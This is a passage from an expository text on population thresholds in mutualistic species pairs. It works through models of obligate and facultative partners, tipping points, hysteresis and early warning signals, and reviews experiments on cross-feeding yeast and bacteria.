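Substituting the first into the second gives 5N₂² − (10 + 5K)N₂ + 1 − K = 0. With K = 0.05, the equilibria are (N₁, N₂) = (0.016, 0.097) and (1.73, 1.95). The lower one is unstable and the upper one is stable, so the system has a threshold again.

The number of individuals that a reintroduction needs differs slightly from the unstable point. If population 2 is at its solitary density of 0.05, population 1 has to start at about 0.04 or more, because it shrinks while population 2 is still responding. With a smaller start, population 1 dies out and population 2, the facultative partner, returns to 0.05, about a fortieth of the density it would have had with population 1.

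The table compares this pair with the others. All pairs have b = 3 and h = s = 1, and obligate partners have d = 0.25. The facultative partners in the last row would each settle at 0.05 alone.

| Pair | Growth rates alone | Unstable point (N₁, N₂) | Stable coexistence (N₁, N₂) | Outcome below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both obligate | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.157, 0.157 | 1.59, 1.59 | Both die out |
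| One obligate, partner rare alone (K = 0.05) | −0.25, 0.05 | 0.016, 0.097 | 1.73, 1.95 | Obligate partner dies out |
| One obligate, partner common alone (K = 0.5) | −0.25, 0.5 | none | 1.88, 2.46 | No threshold |
| Both facultative | 0.05, 0.05 | none | 2.07, 2.07 | No threshold |

Revilla (2015), in *Numerical responses in resource-based mutualisms*, found the same pattern in a model where the partners exchange short-lived food or services, such as flowers. The zero-growth curves of two facultative species always cross once. Those of two obligate species cross twice or not at all, and those of one obligate and one facultative species can cross once, twice or never.

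### What the facultative partner has to gain

A low K creates a threshold only if a larger obligate population can raise its partner's density enough to support itself. If population 2 gained nothing from population 1, it would stay at K whatever population 1 did. Population 1 would then either grow from any starting density or die out from any starting density.

In the example, the obligate population can support its own growth only if its partner gains a fairly large benefit. Just below the critical K, each small increase in N₁ raises N₂ by b₂ times as much, where b₂ is the ceiling on the partner's benefit. The increase in N₂ then raises the density at which population 1 could hold steady by about 2.52 times as much. The product 2.52·b₂ must therefore be greater than 1, so b₂ must be above about 0.4. The pair easily meets this condition with b₂ = 3.

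Encinas-Viso, Revilla and Etienne, in *Shifts in pollinator population structure may jeopardize pollination service*, derived a comparable condition for a facultative plant and an insect that needs its nectar. Their R₀ is the number of adult offspring that an average adult insect leaves when insects are rare, and the insects can grow from rarity if R₀ is above 1. A second number, ω, compares the plant growth that pollination can provide with the growth that the plant manages by itself. If ω is below 1, the insects persist only when R₀ is above 1, and there is no threshold. If ω is above 1, there is also a range with a threshold:

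4ω/(1 + ω)² < R₀ < 1

For ω = 2 this range is narrow, from 0.89 to 1, but for ω = 4 it extends down to 0.64. A plant that gains more from its pollinators can thus support insects that could not establish themselves from small numbers. Once such a population falls below the threshold, it can recover only if more pollinators arrive from elsewhere.

Encinas-Viso and colleagues also separate adult insects, which pollinate, from larvae, which do not. Larvae add nothing to the plant's growth until they mature, so a population with many larvae and few adults can be below the threshold even if its total looks adequate. At equilibrium, the ratio of adults to larvae equals the maturation rate divided by the adult death rate. A pesticide that kills adults therefore reduces pollination and makes a total count more misleading.

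*Dynamics of a general model of host-symbiont interaction* (Foxall, 2019) describes a microbe or other symbiont that can live only in its host, while the host may or may not be able to live alone. If hosts die at a rate of 1, a host that can live alone has two possible outcomes only if its birth rate with the symbiont is higher than the square of its birth rate alone. A host with a birth rate of 1.5 alone would need more than 2.25 with the symbiont, and one with a birth rate of 3 would need more than 9. The symbiont also has to spread between hosts faster than it raises their birth rate. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, which suggests that a thriving host rarely has this kind of threshold.

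Additional partners can remove the threshold too. Revilla shows that a plant population that would decline on its own can persist without a particular pollinator if wind or other animals provide enough pollination. Similarly, *Dynamical transitions in a pollination--herbivory interaction* (2014) reports that more generalist pollinators are more likely to increase when rare. Such species depend on the total help from all their partners, so losing one matters less.

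### Can two facultative partners have a threshold?

One of the highly nonlinear models that Hale and Valdovinos treat as exceptions is the pollination model of Hale and colleagues. In that model, plants attract more visits as they become denser, so the benefit accelerates before it levels off.

In one version of that model, plants alone would settle at a density of 0.08 and pollinators alone at 0.05. Together they have two stable states, one with plants at about 0.15 and pollinators at 0.20, and the other with plants at about 0.70 and pollinators at 0.72. An unstable point lies between these, with plants at about 0.41 and pollinators at 0.45. If the pair falls below the separatrix, the boundary that passes through this point, it moves to the lower-density state, where plants are too sparse for pollinators to find them efficiently.

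Crossing this threshold would reduce the plants' density by almost four-fifths, but neither species would die out. A very small facultative population still grows, because its partner's help can only add to the positive growth rate it has alone. Extinction therefore cannot be a stable outcome, however nonlinear the help is.

The two states also coexist only under narrow conditions. With everything else in the example unchanged, the plants' death rate must be between about 0.693 and 0.706. Below that range only the richer state remains, and above it only the poorer one. Hale and colleagues likewise describe the range of parameters as small, and knew of no direct evidence for two such states in nature.

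In *Global stability of the coexistence equilibrium for a general class of models*, Maxin, Georgescu and colleagues (2017) proved more generally that, for a broad class of models of two facultative species, if there is only one coexistence state, the populations approach it from any start in which both are present. This result does not apply to the pollination example, which has more than one coexistence state.

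Two other exceptions do involve extinction. If the partners impose costs on each other, one facultative species can drive the other extinct by overexploiting it and still survive, as in Holland and DeAngelis's model. A species can also have a strong Allee effect unrelated to its partner. In that case the mutualism may be the remedy, since Maxin and colleagues show that help from a partner can remove the Allee threshold.

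Facultative partners are a weaker safeguard if they recover slowly. Hale and Valdovinos point out that a facultative species that barely grows without its partner may stay scarce long enough for that obligate partner to die out. In the equations, the obligate population becomes extremely small and then recovers, but a real population cannot recover from a fraction of an individual.

A harsher environment can lower a facultative species' density and eventually make it obligate. In the table's third row, the obligate population has no threshold because its partner would settle at 0.5 on its own. If damage to the partner's habitat reduced that figure to 0.05, the pair would move to the second row and have a threshold, even if both populations were still abundant.

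## Why does a gradual decline end in a sudden loss of both?

Most pairs of species start out above their threshold. Usually a new disease, a pesticide or a changing climate then slowly worsens conditions for one partner, and both populations shrink gradually. The worsening conditions lower the densities at which the pair can coexist and raise the threshold, and both populations crash when those densities and the threshold meet.

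### Where coexistence disappears

In the symmetric pair with saturating help (b = 3, h = s = 1), each partner would shrink at a rate of 0.25 alone, and together both settle at 1.59. If conditions worsen only for the second partner, the rate at which it would shrink alone (d₂) rises above 0.25. The first partner's own rates stay the same.

Population 1 holds steady where

N₁ = 3N₂/(1 + N₂) − 0.25 = (11N₂ − 1)/(4(1 + N₂))

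and population 2 holds steady where

d₂ = 3N₁/(1 + N₁) − N₂

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

d₂ = (11N₂ − 1)/(5N₂ + 1) − N₂

For each density of population 2, this equation gives the value of d₂ at which both populations can hold steady. Densities of 0.2 and 1.4 both give 0.4, so at d₂ = 0.4 the pair has an unstable equilibrium at the lower density and a stable one at the higher. The slope of the right-hand side, 16/(5N₂ + 1)² − 1, is zero at N₂ = 0.6, where the right-hand side reaches its maximum of 0.8 and N₁ is 0.875. If d₂ is any higher, there are no densities at which both populations can hold steady, so the fold is at d₂ = 0.8.

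| d₂ | Coexistence (N₁, N₂) | Unstable point (N₁, N₂) | Time for a small loss shared by both to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.59, 1.59 | 0.16, 0.16 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 1.50, 1.40 | 0.25, 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.33, 1.11 | 0.42, 0.29 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.20, 0.94 | 0.55, 0.36 | 2.2 |
| 0.75 | 1.11, 0.83 | 0.64, 0.42 | 3.3 |
| 0.79 | 0.98, 0.69 | 0.77, 0.52 | 8.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.875, 0.60 | 0.875, 0.60 | no recovery |

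The decline speeds up because each partner's losses cause further losses in the other. Suppose a slight rise in d₂ directly removes 100 individuals from population 2. When d₂ is near 0.25, the weaker help reduces the sustainable size of population 1 by 45, which reduces that of population 2 by another 20. The next round removes only 4 more from population 2, and its total loss comes to about 125. When d₂ is near 0.7, each round is half as large as the one before, so a direct loss of 100 grows to about 200. At 0.8, each round is as large as the last, so the losses never stop adding up.

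Both populations die out past the fold, including population 1, whose own conditions never changed. When the equilibrium disappears, population 1 is still at 55 per cent of its original density and population 2 is at 38 per cent.

A partner can go extinct this way even when its own conditions improve. In *Periodic Oscillations and Transient Dynamics Caused by Saturating Density-Dependent Benefits and Costs*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) modelled two obligate partners that each lose something by helping the other. They raised the benefit that species 1 received and cut species 2's by the same amount. When the benefits became very unequal, species 2 died out, followed by species 1.

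### Why restoring the old conditions is not enough

If d₂ stays above 0.8 until both populations are nearly extinct, returning it to its original value of 0.25 does not bring them back, because extinction is stable at that value too.

Ecologists call this hysteresis. Latty and Dakos (2019), reviewing thresholds in pollination systems, describe it as a difference between the pathways to degradation and restoration. *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems* gives Northwest Atlantic cod as a suspected single-species case. Fishing stopped after the stocks collapsed in the 1990s, but they showed few signs of recovery thirty years later.

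The pair can recover unaided only if population 1 can grow when it is rare, which requires population 2 to reach a density of 1/11 by itself. Population 2 can do that only if its births exceed its deaths without help by more than 0.091 per head. This means d₂ must fall below −0.091, whereas the pair once flourished at 0.25. Some members of population 1 must also have survived or arrive from elsewhere.

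The alternative is to reintroduce both species at densities above the separatrix. With d₂ back at 0.25, a density slightly above 0.157 for each species is enough, about a tenth of what the forest once held. If d₂ has only fallen to 0.6, the balance point is at densities of 0.42 and 0.29, so the reintroduction must be two or three times as large when the environment is only partly repaired.

Recovery is easier when one side can live alone. Lever (2020), in *Systemic Risk in Ecosystems*, describes simulations of 25 plant species and 25 pollinator species that help each other. The plants could grow without pollinators, and a low rate of immigration kept any species from disappearing permanently. The simulations raised the pollinators' mortality in small steps until every pollinator species had collapsed, then lowered it again. The pollinators recovered, but often only after mortality had fallen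 well below the level at which they had collapsed.

The number of species that collapsed at once depended on which species interacted. When the links were random and sparse, the community usually lost a few species at a time. In nested communities, where specialists interact with a subset of the generalists' partners, nearly all the pollinators collapsed together. Nested communities withstood higher mortality because pollinators that share plants support one another indirectly, but after a collapse, mortality had to fall further before they recovered. *Facultative mutualisms* similarly concludes that, for habitat-forming species such as corals, help from partners can increase resistance to stress but also make eventual collapse more sudden and harder to reverse.

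### Why the collapse can come late

Just past the fold, both populations barely change for a long time before they collapse, because near the old equilibrium the gains from mutual help still almost balance the losses.

With d₂ held at 0.81, population 2 takes about 43 units of time to fall from 0.7 to 0.5, then only about 20 to fall from 0.5 to 0.1. For comparison, an uncrowded population shrinking at a rate of 0.25 halves in 2.8 units. The delay is roughly proportional to 1/√(d₂ − 0.8), so it is longest for pairs barely past the fold.

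Song and colleagues found much longer delays in their model. In one run just beyond a fold, the densities of the two species stayed almost constant for about 6,000 generations and then changed abruptly, although conditions were constant throughout. Both species survived, and their densities kept oscillating. In another run, the oscillations looked permanent, but both species eventually went extinct. The delays are long because Song and colleagues set the parameters extremely close to the critical values. A real environment would not hold them there for thousands of generations.

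The delay before the crash also makes the limit easy to misjudge. If d₂ rises by 0.001 per unit of time, the crash comes about 43 time units after the fold, when d₂ is already about 0.84. An observer who took the value of d₂ at the crash as the limit would set it too high.

Long-lived individuals can hide the problem for even longer. Suppose a tree species depends on one animal to disperse its seeds, the animal has vanished, and 1 per cent of the adult trees die each year. After 69 years, half the trees are still standing, although no seedlings have replaced the dead ones. Ecologists use the term extinction debt for future extinctions that past damage has already made inevitable. A survey of seedlings could reveal the debt within a few years, much sooner than a count of adults.

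In the model, dividing all of population 1's rates by ten has a similar effect. The equilibria and the fold stay where they were, because gains and losses shrink by the same factor and so still cancel at the same population sizes. But population 1 now responds ten times more slowly to the loss of its partner.

The delay also leaves time to act. In the example with d₂ at 0.81, returning d₂ to 0.25 at any time before population 2 fell to about 0.1 would save both populations, because until then the pair is above the separatrix for d₂ = 0.25. Hysteresis sets in once the densities have fallen below that separatrix, which can be long after the fold.

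### Collapse by chance

A pair can also collapse while coexistence is still possible. As d₂ rises, the unstable point moves closer to the coexistence point, so smaller disturbances can push the pair across the separatrix. Suppose a drought kills half of each population. When d₂ is 0.7, the populations fall to 0.60 and 0.47, which is above the unstable point at 0.55 and 0.36, and both recover. When d₂ is 0.75, they fall to 0.55 and 0.41, which is below the unstable point at 0.64 and 0.42, and both die out.

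Many small fluctuations can add up to the same result. Feng, Qiu and Wang (2024) studied this in *Tipping Points in Seed Dispersal Mutualism Driven by Environmental Stochasticity*, using the seed-dispersal model of Hale and colleagues. They set the growth rates so that each partner declines without the other, at −0.2 for the plants and −0.5 for the animals. Without noise, the pair coexists at densities of 2.14 plants and 5.27 animals, and the unstable point is at 0.71 and 1.68.

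Feng and colleagues then let both death rates vary at random, with a noise intensity σ that is roughly the standard deviation of a population's growth rate over one unit of time. They calculated the region around the coexistence point where the pair would usually stay, and found that it first touches the separatrix when σ is about 0.14. They treat this as the critical noise level, beyond which collapse becomes much more likely. A few of their 2,000 simulated pairs died out by time 2,000 even when σ was 0.1, so the limit isn't sharp.

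Feng and colleagues also ran 10,000 simulations starting just on the safe side of the unstable point, at 0.8 plants and 2 animals. Stronger noise made collapse faster and more likely, until every run ended in extinction. When simulations started just on the other side, at 0.6 plants and 1.6 animals, noise rescued some pairs that would otherwise have died out. Moderate noise rescued the most, because weak noise seldom pushed a pair across the separatrix and strong noise pushed pairs back. Feng and colleagues are inconsistent about whose noise helps, crediting variation in the animals in their abstract but describing variation in the plants as more beneficial in their results.

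Such rescues are temporary in this model. One of the paper's theorems implies that two obligate partners eventually die out under any amount of this kind of noise. Random variation eventually carries the pair across the separatrix, and a pair that has become very rare tends to keep declining. Weaker noise lets the pair last longer, and if the coexistence point is also far from the separatrix, extinction can take so long that it has no practical importance. Raising d₂ shortens this time well before the fold.

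### Slower recovery as a warning

The last column of the table suggests that slower recovery from small losses could be a sign of an approaching fold. At d₂ = 0.25, a small loss shared by both partners halves in 0.8 units of time. At 0.79, it takes 8.1 units, about ten times as long. Ecologists call this critical slowing down. It happens because each partner's shortage holds back the other's recovery, which is the same feedback that drives the collapse.

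Slower recovery affects ordinary fluctuations, so in principle researchers can detect it without disturbing the populations. The correlation between successive measurements of density (the autocorrelation) rises. In the example, the correlation between measurements one unit of time apart would rise from about 0.4 to about 0.9. The effects of random shocks also last longer and accumulate, so the variance rises, by roughly a factor of ten if the shocks stay the same size.

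Close to the fold, joint rises or falls in the two populations fade more slowly than imbalances between them. At d₂ = 0.79, a surplus of one partner combined with a deficit of the other still halves in about 0.4 time units, so the fluctuations that remain are mostly joint ones. Lever, van de Leemput and colleagues (2020), in *Foreseeing the future of mutualistic communities beyond collapse*, propose using this difference in recovery speed to predict which species in a larger community will be lost. They tested the idea only on simulated communities, which recovered most slowly in the direction of the state they were about to enter.

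The clearest experimental evidence comes from yeast. In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) grew budding yeast in sucrose, which the cells break down outside their bodies. Each cell can use sugar that its neighbours release, so cells in a moderately dense culture grow about 40 per cent faster than cells in a sparse one. Every day the researchers moved a small fraction of each culture to fresh medium, which has the same effect as a high death rate. At a dilution factor of 750, for example, they transferred one part in 750.

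They repeated this at eight dilution factors, starting cultures at many densities to locate the stable density and the threshold at each factor. At a factor of 250, every culture survived. Between 500 and 1,600, dense cultures settled at a stable density and sparse ones died out. As the factor rose, the stable density fell and the threshold rose, as in the table above. Beyond the factor at which the two met, every culture collapsed.

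Dai and colleagues then tested how much disturbance the cultures could survive. They added salt at 30 grams per litre for one day to cultures with dilution factors between 250 and 825. Cultures with low dilution factors recovered, while those with higher factors fell below the threshold and died out.

To look for warning signs, they followed at least 46 replicate cultures at each dilution factor for five days after the cultures had settled. As the cultures approached the fold, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) increased more than fourfold and the standard deviation more than doubled. Both began to rise at a dilution factor of about 1,000. The autocorrelation time, which measures how long a fluctuation persists, rose from less than two days to more than a week, mostly above a factor of 1,200. Skewness (how lopsided the fluctuations are), another proposed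 warning sign, did not change systematically. Variance and autocorrelation time also rose when Bose and colleagues simulated 500 replicate populations with an Allee effect.

The yeast experiment concerns cooperation within one species, and its fold comes from an Allee effect. Two balanced obligate partners behave like a single population with a strong Allee effect, so similar signals should appear in mutualisms, but the yeast results cannot confirm that.

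The design was also much more favourable than any field study could be. Dai and colleagues had dozens of identical populations under constant conditions and compared groups held at different distances from the fold. A conservationist usually has one population, and conditions change during the measurements. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the long series of measurements needed to detect slowing down are often hard to obtain in the field. Jeff Gore, who led the laboratory, told MIT News that sudden changes do occur in the wild but that it is "very hard to prove" that this mechanism causes them.

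Even in the laboratory, measurements become harder near the fold, because the data get noisier and cultures have to be observed for longer. In a later yeast study, *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, cultures were stable at a dilution factor of 1,400 and died out at 1,600, but the researchers had to fit a model to place the tipping point at about 1,505.

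### When the signals fail

Studies outside the laboratory have been much less encouraging. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, looked for abrupt changes in plankton records from nine lakes, some of them several decades long. Of the eighteen groups they examined, the plant and animal plankton of each lake, only four had changes with the features of a true fold, including hysteresis, and they call even these classifications a best guess.

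They then tested whether warning signals could distinguish the records that led to such a transition from those that did not. The best method, which combined information from several species, was right 59 per cent of the time on monthly data and 71 per cent on yearly data, with wide margins of error that included 50 per cent. Most of the others did no better than chance. One version of a machine-learning model correctly identified 92 per cent of the monthly series that were heading for a transition, but only 20 per cent of those that were not. These figures are optimistic, because O'Brien and colleagues had first chosen the data processing that worked best on the lakes with transitions.

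*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to conservation practice. It used temperatures recorded every 20 minutes in ten honeybee hives in northern Italy. Parasitic mites infested five of the hives, which later collapsed, and beekeepers treated the other five, which survived.

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the hives that collapsed, as the theory predicts, but they often did in the healthy ones too. Proverbio and colleagues scored each signal by how well it separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Variance scored 0.32 on daily averages and 0.53 on the full data, and autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38, respectively. The average temperature, which falls as a colony weakens, did slightly better at 0.57 and 0.66.

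Their simulations suggest that the signals also take too long to appear. In a simulated record of one year, no lasting signal reached statistical significance, however often the colony was sampled. In a record of 10,000 days, signals became detectable after about 1,600 days, or more than four years, while infested colonies can collapse within one or two years.

The study has limited implications for other species because it covers ten hives and temperature is an imprecise measure of a colony's strength. In the models Proverbio and colleagues analysed, the healthy state also shrinks smoothly to zero as mortality rises, so there is no fold and the warning signals may be weaker. They add that even an unreliable alert could be useful if it gave a beekeeper a month to act.

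Other failures follow from the theory itself. Critical slowing down appears when conditions change gradually and random shocks are small, so it gives no warning of a collapse caused by one large shock. *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown* lists rapid change and imprecise observations as further reasons a warning may never come. A pair that chance pushes across the separatrix well before the fold may therefore show no signal. False alarms also occur. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify whole classes of systems that always show the signals even though they have no tipping point.

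Recovery time gives a late warning even in the worked example, where the fold is real and the change is gradual. It does not triple until d₂ is about 0.71, and by then population 2 has already lost more than 40 per cent of its original density. An ordinary count would have shown the decline sooner. But a count does not locate the threshold, since a 40 per cent decline could be harmless in a pair whose fold is far away. To locate it, researchers must estimate how strongly each partner's growth depends on the other's density, by varying one partner's density and measuring the response.

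## Have these thresholds been measured in the laboratory?

Microbes suit this kind of measurement because researchers can mix two strains at chosen densities, run dozens of cultures side by side and see the outcome within days.

In the usual design, each of two strains lacks a gene for making an essential nutrient, such as an amino acid, and depends on the other strain to release it. Biologists call this cross-feeding. In a medium that contains neither nutrient, neither strain can grow alone, so the two are obligate partners. Often both strains belong to one species, such as baker's yeast or *Escherichia coli*, but they do not interbreed, so they behave as separate populations.

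Dilution acts as the death rate. If researchers move a tenth of a culture into fresh medium every day, the culture loses nine cells in ten, and the rest must divide about 3.3 times a day (log₂ 10) to replace them. Averaged over the day, this is a per-capita death rate of ln(10), or about 2.3 per day. A higher dilution factor raises the death rate of both partners equally, without changing the cells.

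### A minimum starting density

In *Synthetic cooperation in engineered yeast populations* (2007), Shou, Ram and Vilar described an obligate pair they built from two yeast strains with no previous relationship. One strain needed adenine and overproduced lysine, and the other needed lysine and overproduced adenine. Mixed cultures could grow to about 50 million cells per millilitre with neither nutrient in the medium. Without the mutations for overproduction, the mixture died out.

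The yeast released the nutrients only when close to death, which made cooperation precarious. Without lysine, the adenine makers began to die after about 10 hours. The lysine makers survived without adenine for about 70 hours, so most adenine makers had died before the lysine was released. The few survivors could multiply only if enough lysine makers had died to raise lysine to a usable concentration.

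Shou and colleagues calculated how many lysine makers that would take. The adenine makers recover if they grow faster than they die, which requires a lysine-maker density of at least

D·K·c/(V·s)

Here D is the death rate of the starving adenine makers, V is their maximum rate of lysine uptake, K is the lysine concentration at which they reach half that rate, c is the lysine needed to make one new cell, and s is the lysine that each lysine maker releases. The expression is the saturating model's partner-density threshold, dh/(b − d), when b is much larger than d, with b = V/c and h = K/s. With the measured values, the threshold is about 60,000 lysine makers per millilitre. The starting density can be lower because both strains first grow a little on stored nutrients, and the lysine makers then grow on adenine from the dying adenine makers.

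Cultures that started well below the calculated boundary always died out, and those that started well above it always survived. Near the boundary, the outcome depended on chance. Of three cultures that started with 11,000 cells of each strain per millilitre, one died out and two grew to saturation. These results are better evidence than the match between the leaf-cutter model and growing colonies, because the boundary came from measurements of each strain by itself and the cultures tested both sides of it.

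A large surplus of one partner did little harm. At a total of about 500,000 cells per millilitre, all replicates survived at ratios of lysine makers to adenine makers from 1:100,000 to 10,000:1. At more extreme ratios, some cultures failed because they contained only a few cells of the rarer strain. Shou and colleagues calculated that a culture must start with about nine adenine makers for one to still be alive when lysine becomes available, regardless of the number of lysine makers.

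The threshold can change over generations. Shou and colleagues grew five mixed cultures nearly to saturation, then put them through ten rounds of dilution and regrowth, about 70 generations. At the start, the cultures needed roughly 1,000 to 10,000 cells per millilitre to recover from a dilution. By the end, they needed 10 to 100. Shou and colleagues did not identify the cause, but suggested that the cells might have become better at surviving starvation, or might be releasing nutrients sooner or in larger amounts.

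Partners that exchange different kinds of help can have a threshold too. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial coordination in a mutually beneficial bacterial community enhances its antibiotic resistance*, paired two strains of *E. coli*, neither of which grew alone in a medium containing lactose and an antibiotic. The first strain was vulnerable to the antibiotic, but it could digest lactose and released by-products that the second could eat. The second could not digest lactose, but it made an enzyme that destroys the antibiotic.

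Li and colleagues loaded 46 mixtures at different densities into a chamber 1.6 millimetres across and counted the bacteria after 20 hours. They measured starting density as optical density, which is how cloudy a culture is. Below 1.0 almost no community grew, above 2.0 almost all did, and in between the chance of growth rose with density. Errors in loading and image processing prevented a more exact estimate, and only three of the samples started above 3.0.

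One community that started at a density of about 2.5 shrank for the first eight hours and then recovered. During those eight hours, the resistant bacteria multiplied near the edges of the chamber, where the antibiotic entered, and the lactose digesters survived in the centre. Li and colleagues conclude that, besides density, the arrangement and ratio of the strains also affect survival, which a model of well-mixed populations cannot capture.

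### From mutual need to competition

*Resource Availability Modulates the Cooperative and Competitive Nature of a Microbial Cross-Feeding Mutualism* (Hoek, Axelrod and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that varied how much two yeast strains needed each other. One strain could not make tryptophan and overproduced leucine, and the other could not make leucine and overproduced tryptophan. The researchers added both amino acids to the medium, always with eight times as much leucine as tryptophan, and diluted the cultures tenfold every day.

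Grown alone, the leucine makers needed at least 2 micromolar (µM) tryptophan to grow fast enough to offset the dilution, and the tryptophan makers needed at least 32 µM leucine. The strains survived on less when grown together. The table shows what happened as the supply increased.

| Tryptophan and leucine added (µM) | Relationship between the strains |
|---|---|
| None or very little | Both die out |
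| 1 and 8 | Each needs the other |
| About 2 and 16 | Only the tryptophan makers need their partner |
| 8 and 64 | Each can live alone but does better with the other |
| 32 and 256 | They coexist, but the leucine makers would do better alone |
| Highest levels, up to 200 and 1,600 | The leucine makers displace the tryptophan makers |

The third row follows from what each strain needs alone. Hoek and colleagues also found a parasitic stage, in which only the tryptophan makers gained, and a stage in which each strain reduced the other's density. Once amino acids are plentiful, the strains only compete, because they are nearly identical and use the same other resources. The tryptophan makers then lose because they are about 7.5 per cent less fit. For cultures that had not settled after seven days, Hoek and colleagues estimated the final densities from the strains' growth.

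To look for a threshold in starting density, the researchers grew cultures from 48 combinations of total density and strain ratio. At 1 µM tryptophan and 8 µM leucine, where the strains were obligate partners, the ratio quickly moved to about 1:1. Cultures that then had enough cells slowly grew to the coexistence density, while those that had started too small or too unbalanced died out. This is the pattern expected near a saddle point.

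At 32 and 256 µM the order reversed, with the total settling quickly while the ratio was still changing after five days. Hoek and colleagues propose using this difference to judge how close a natural pair is to collapse without growing each partner alone. They demonstrated it at three nutrient levels, only one of which was near collapse.

Their model has a fold. The equation for the leucine makers, X, is

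dX/dt = X·((Y + a)/(Y + a + κ)·(1 − X − Y) − δ)

where Y is the density of tryptophan makers, a is the supply of amino acids, κ is the level of help that gives half the maximum growth, and δ is the loss from dilution. The bracket 1 − X − Y represents competition for everything else. The equation for Y is similar, with slightly slower growth and twice as much help from each partner. Hoek and colleagues set κ at 0.12 and δ at 0.5.

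With these values, a few leucine makers can grow alone only if a/(a + 0.12) is greater than 0.5, which requires a above 0.12. Solving both equations gives a fold at a ≈ 0.082. When a is between 0.082 and 0.12, the pair has a threshold. At a = 0.09, for example, the strains coexist at a combined density of 0.23, and the unstable point is at 0.115. Below 0.082 both strains always die out, and above 0.12 joint extinction is no longer stable.

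The model correctly predicts the order of the stages but only roughly predicts the concentrations at which they occur. If a is proportional to concentration, then a = 0.12 corresponds to the 2 µM of tryptophan that the leucine makers need without their partner, and the fold should be at about 1.4 µM, but the real pair survived at 1 µM. Hoek and colleagues had adapted the strains beforehand through seven rounds of growth with scarce amino acids, and the adapted cells grew much better at low concentrations than the original ones.

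### How dilution creates a threshold

Most of the models discussed so far assume how one population's density affects the other's growth. Vet, Gelens and Gonze (2020), in *Mutualistic cross-feeding in microbial systems generates bistability via an Allee effect*, started from the nutrients instead. In their chemostat model, each of two species needs its own food and a nutrient that the other releases. The feed contains both foods and a little of each exchanged nutrient.

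Every new cell takes fixed amounts of nutrients out of the medium and adds a fixed amount of the one its partner needs. The remaining nutrients can therefore be calculated from the cell densities once the vessel has run for a while. For two identical species at equal density ρ, and when nutrients are scarce, the equations reduce to

dρ/dt = ρ(r(C − ρ)(a + ρ) − d)

where C − ρ represents the food that is left and a + ρ the nutrient from the partner, with a standing for the amount in the feed. The growth speed is r, and d is the dilution rate. Without dilution, per-capita growth is positive even at very low density and rises at first as the cells become more common. This is a weak Allee effect.

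Dilution subtracts the same amount from per-capita growth at every density. With r and C both 1 and a at 0.1, per-capita growth before dilution is 0.1 in a nearly empty vessel and peaks at 0.3025 when ρ is 0.45. A dilution rate between 0.1 and 0.3025 makes net growth negative at low density but leaves it positive at medium density, so the Allee effect becomes strong.

| Dilution rate (d) | Threshold density | Coexistence density | Outcome |
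|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | none | 0.95 | Both always survive |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.77 | Depends on starting density |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Depends on starting density |
| 0.35 | none | none | Both always wash out |

The lower limit, 0.1, is also the dilution rate above which neither species could grow without the other. Dilution creates the threshold here by turning two facultative partners into obligate ones. If the feed contained none of the exchanged nutrients, a would be zero and any dilution would make the partners obligate.

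A threshold also requires the two species together to release more of the exchanged nutrients than they use. Otherwise, growth just slows with crowding. In Vet and colleagues' version of this condition, the product of two ratios, one for each species, must be above 1. Shou and colleagues had derived a similar condition for their yeast. The adenine from one dying adenine maker feeds new lysine makers, whose deaths release enough lysine for about 22 new adenine makers. The yeast pair therefore met the condition easily, and failed at low density only because the nutrients were too dilute.

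Vet and colleagues also simulated hysteresis. They raised the dilution rate in steps of 0.08, and both species collapsed at 0.24. Returning the rate to 0.16, where the pair had coexisted, did not stop the decline. The populations recovered only at 0.08, when the nutrients in the feed were enough for a few cells to grow unaided, and a real vessel could have lost its last cell by then.

This work is entirely theoretical and uses hypothetical parameter values. The reduced equation also overstates how much dilution the pair can survive. With the values in the main example, the pair collapses in the full model at about half the dilution rate that the reduced equation predicts.

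### When one partner weakens

In theory, harming one obligate partner should also harm the other, even if the cause has no direct effect on it. Adamowicz, Flynn and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-feeding modulates antibiotic tolerance in bacterial communities*, tested this with three species of bacteria that depended on one another for nutrients. They measured the dose of each of two antibiotics needed to stop each species from growing. In every case, the resistant species stopped growing at lower doses when they depended on more sensitive ones than when they grew alone.

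Adamowicz and colleagues expected the whole community to fail at the dose that stopped its most sensitive member, the "weakest link", but found exceptions. *Obligate mutualistic cooperation limits evolvability* (2022) gives this prediction less support. In its experiments with obligate pairs of *E. coli*, only ampicillin-treated cultures fitted the prediction. With some other antibiotics, pairs that had evolved together generally became more resistant than their tyrosine-requiring strain was when grown alone.

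Phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, can infect one partner without infecting the other. In *Lytic bacteriophage have diverse indirect effects in a synthetic cross-feeding community* (2019), *E. coli* digested lactose and released acetate for *Salmonella enterica*, which supplied the methionine that *E. coli* needed. A phage against either species delayed the pair's growth but did not lower its final yield. *Phage cocktail strategies for the suppression of a pathogen in a cross‐feeding coculture* (2020) tested a similar pair. A phage against *Salmonella*, the slower grower, suppressed *E. coli* as effectively as phages against both species did, because the slower partner limited how fast the pair could recover.

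These experiments show that damage passes from one partner to the other, but they do not show a joint collapse. Melero-Jiménez, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) came much closer to showing one in *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium*. They paired an *E. coli* strain that could not make isoleucine with one that could not make methionine, and exposed 48 cultures to salt and another 48 to p-nitrophenol, a chemical that damages cell membranes. The experiment ran for 20 rounds of growth and dilution, or about 80 generations.

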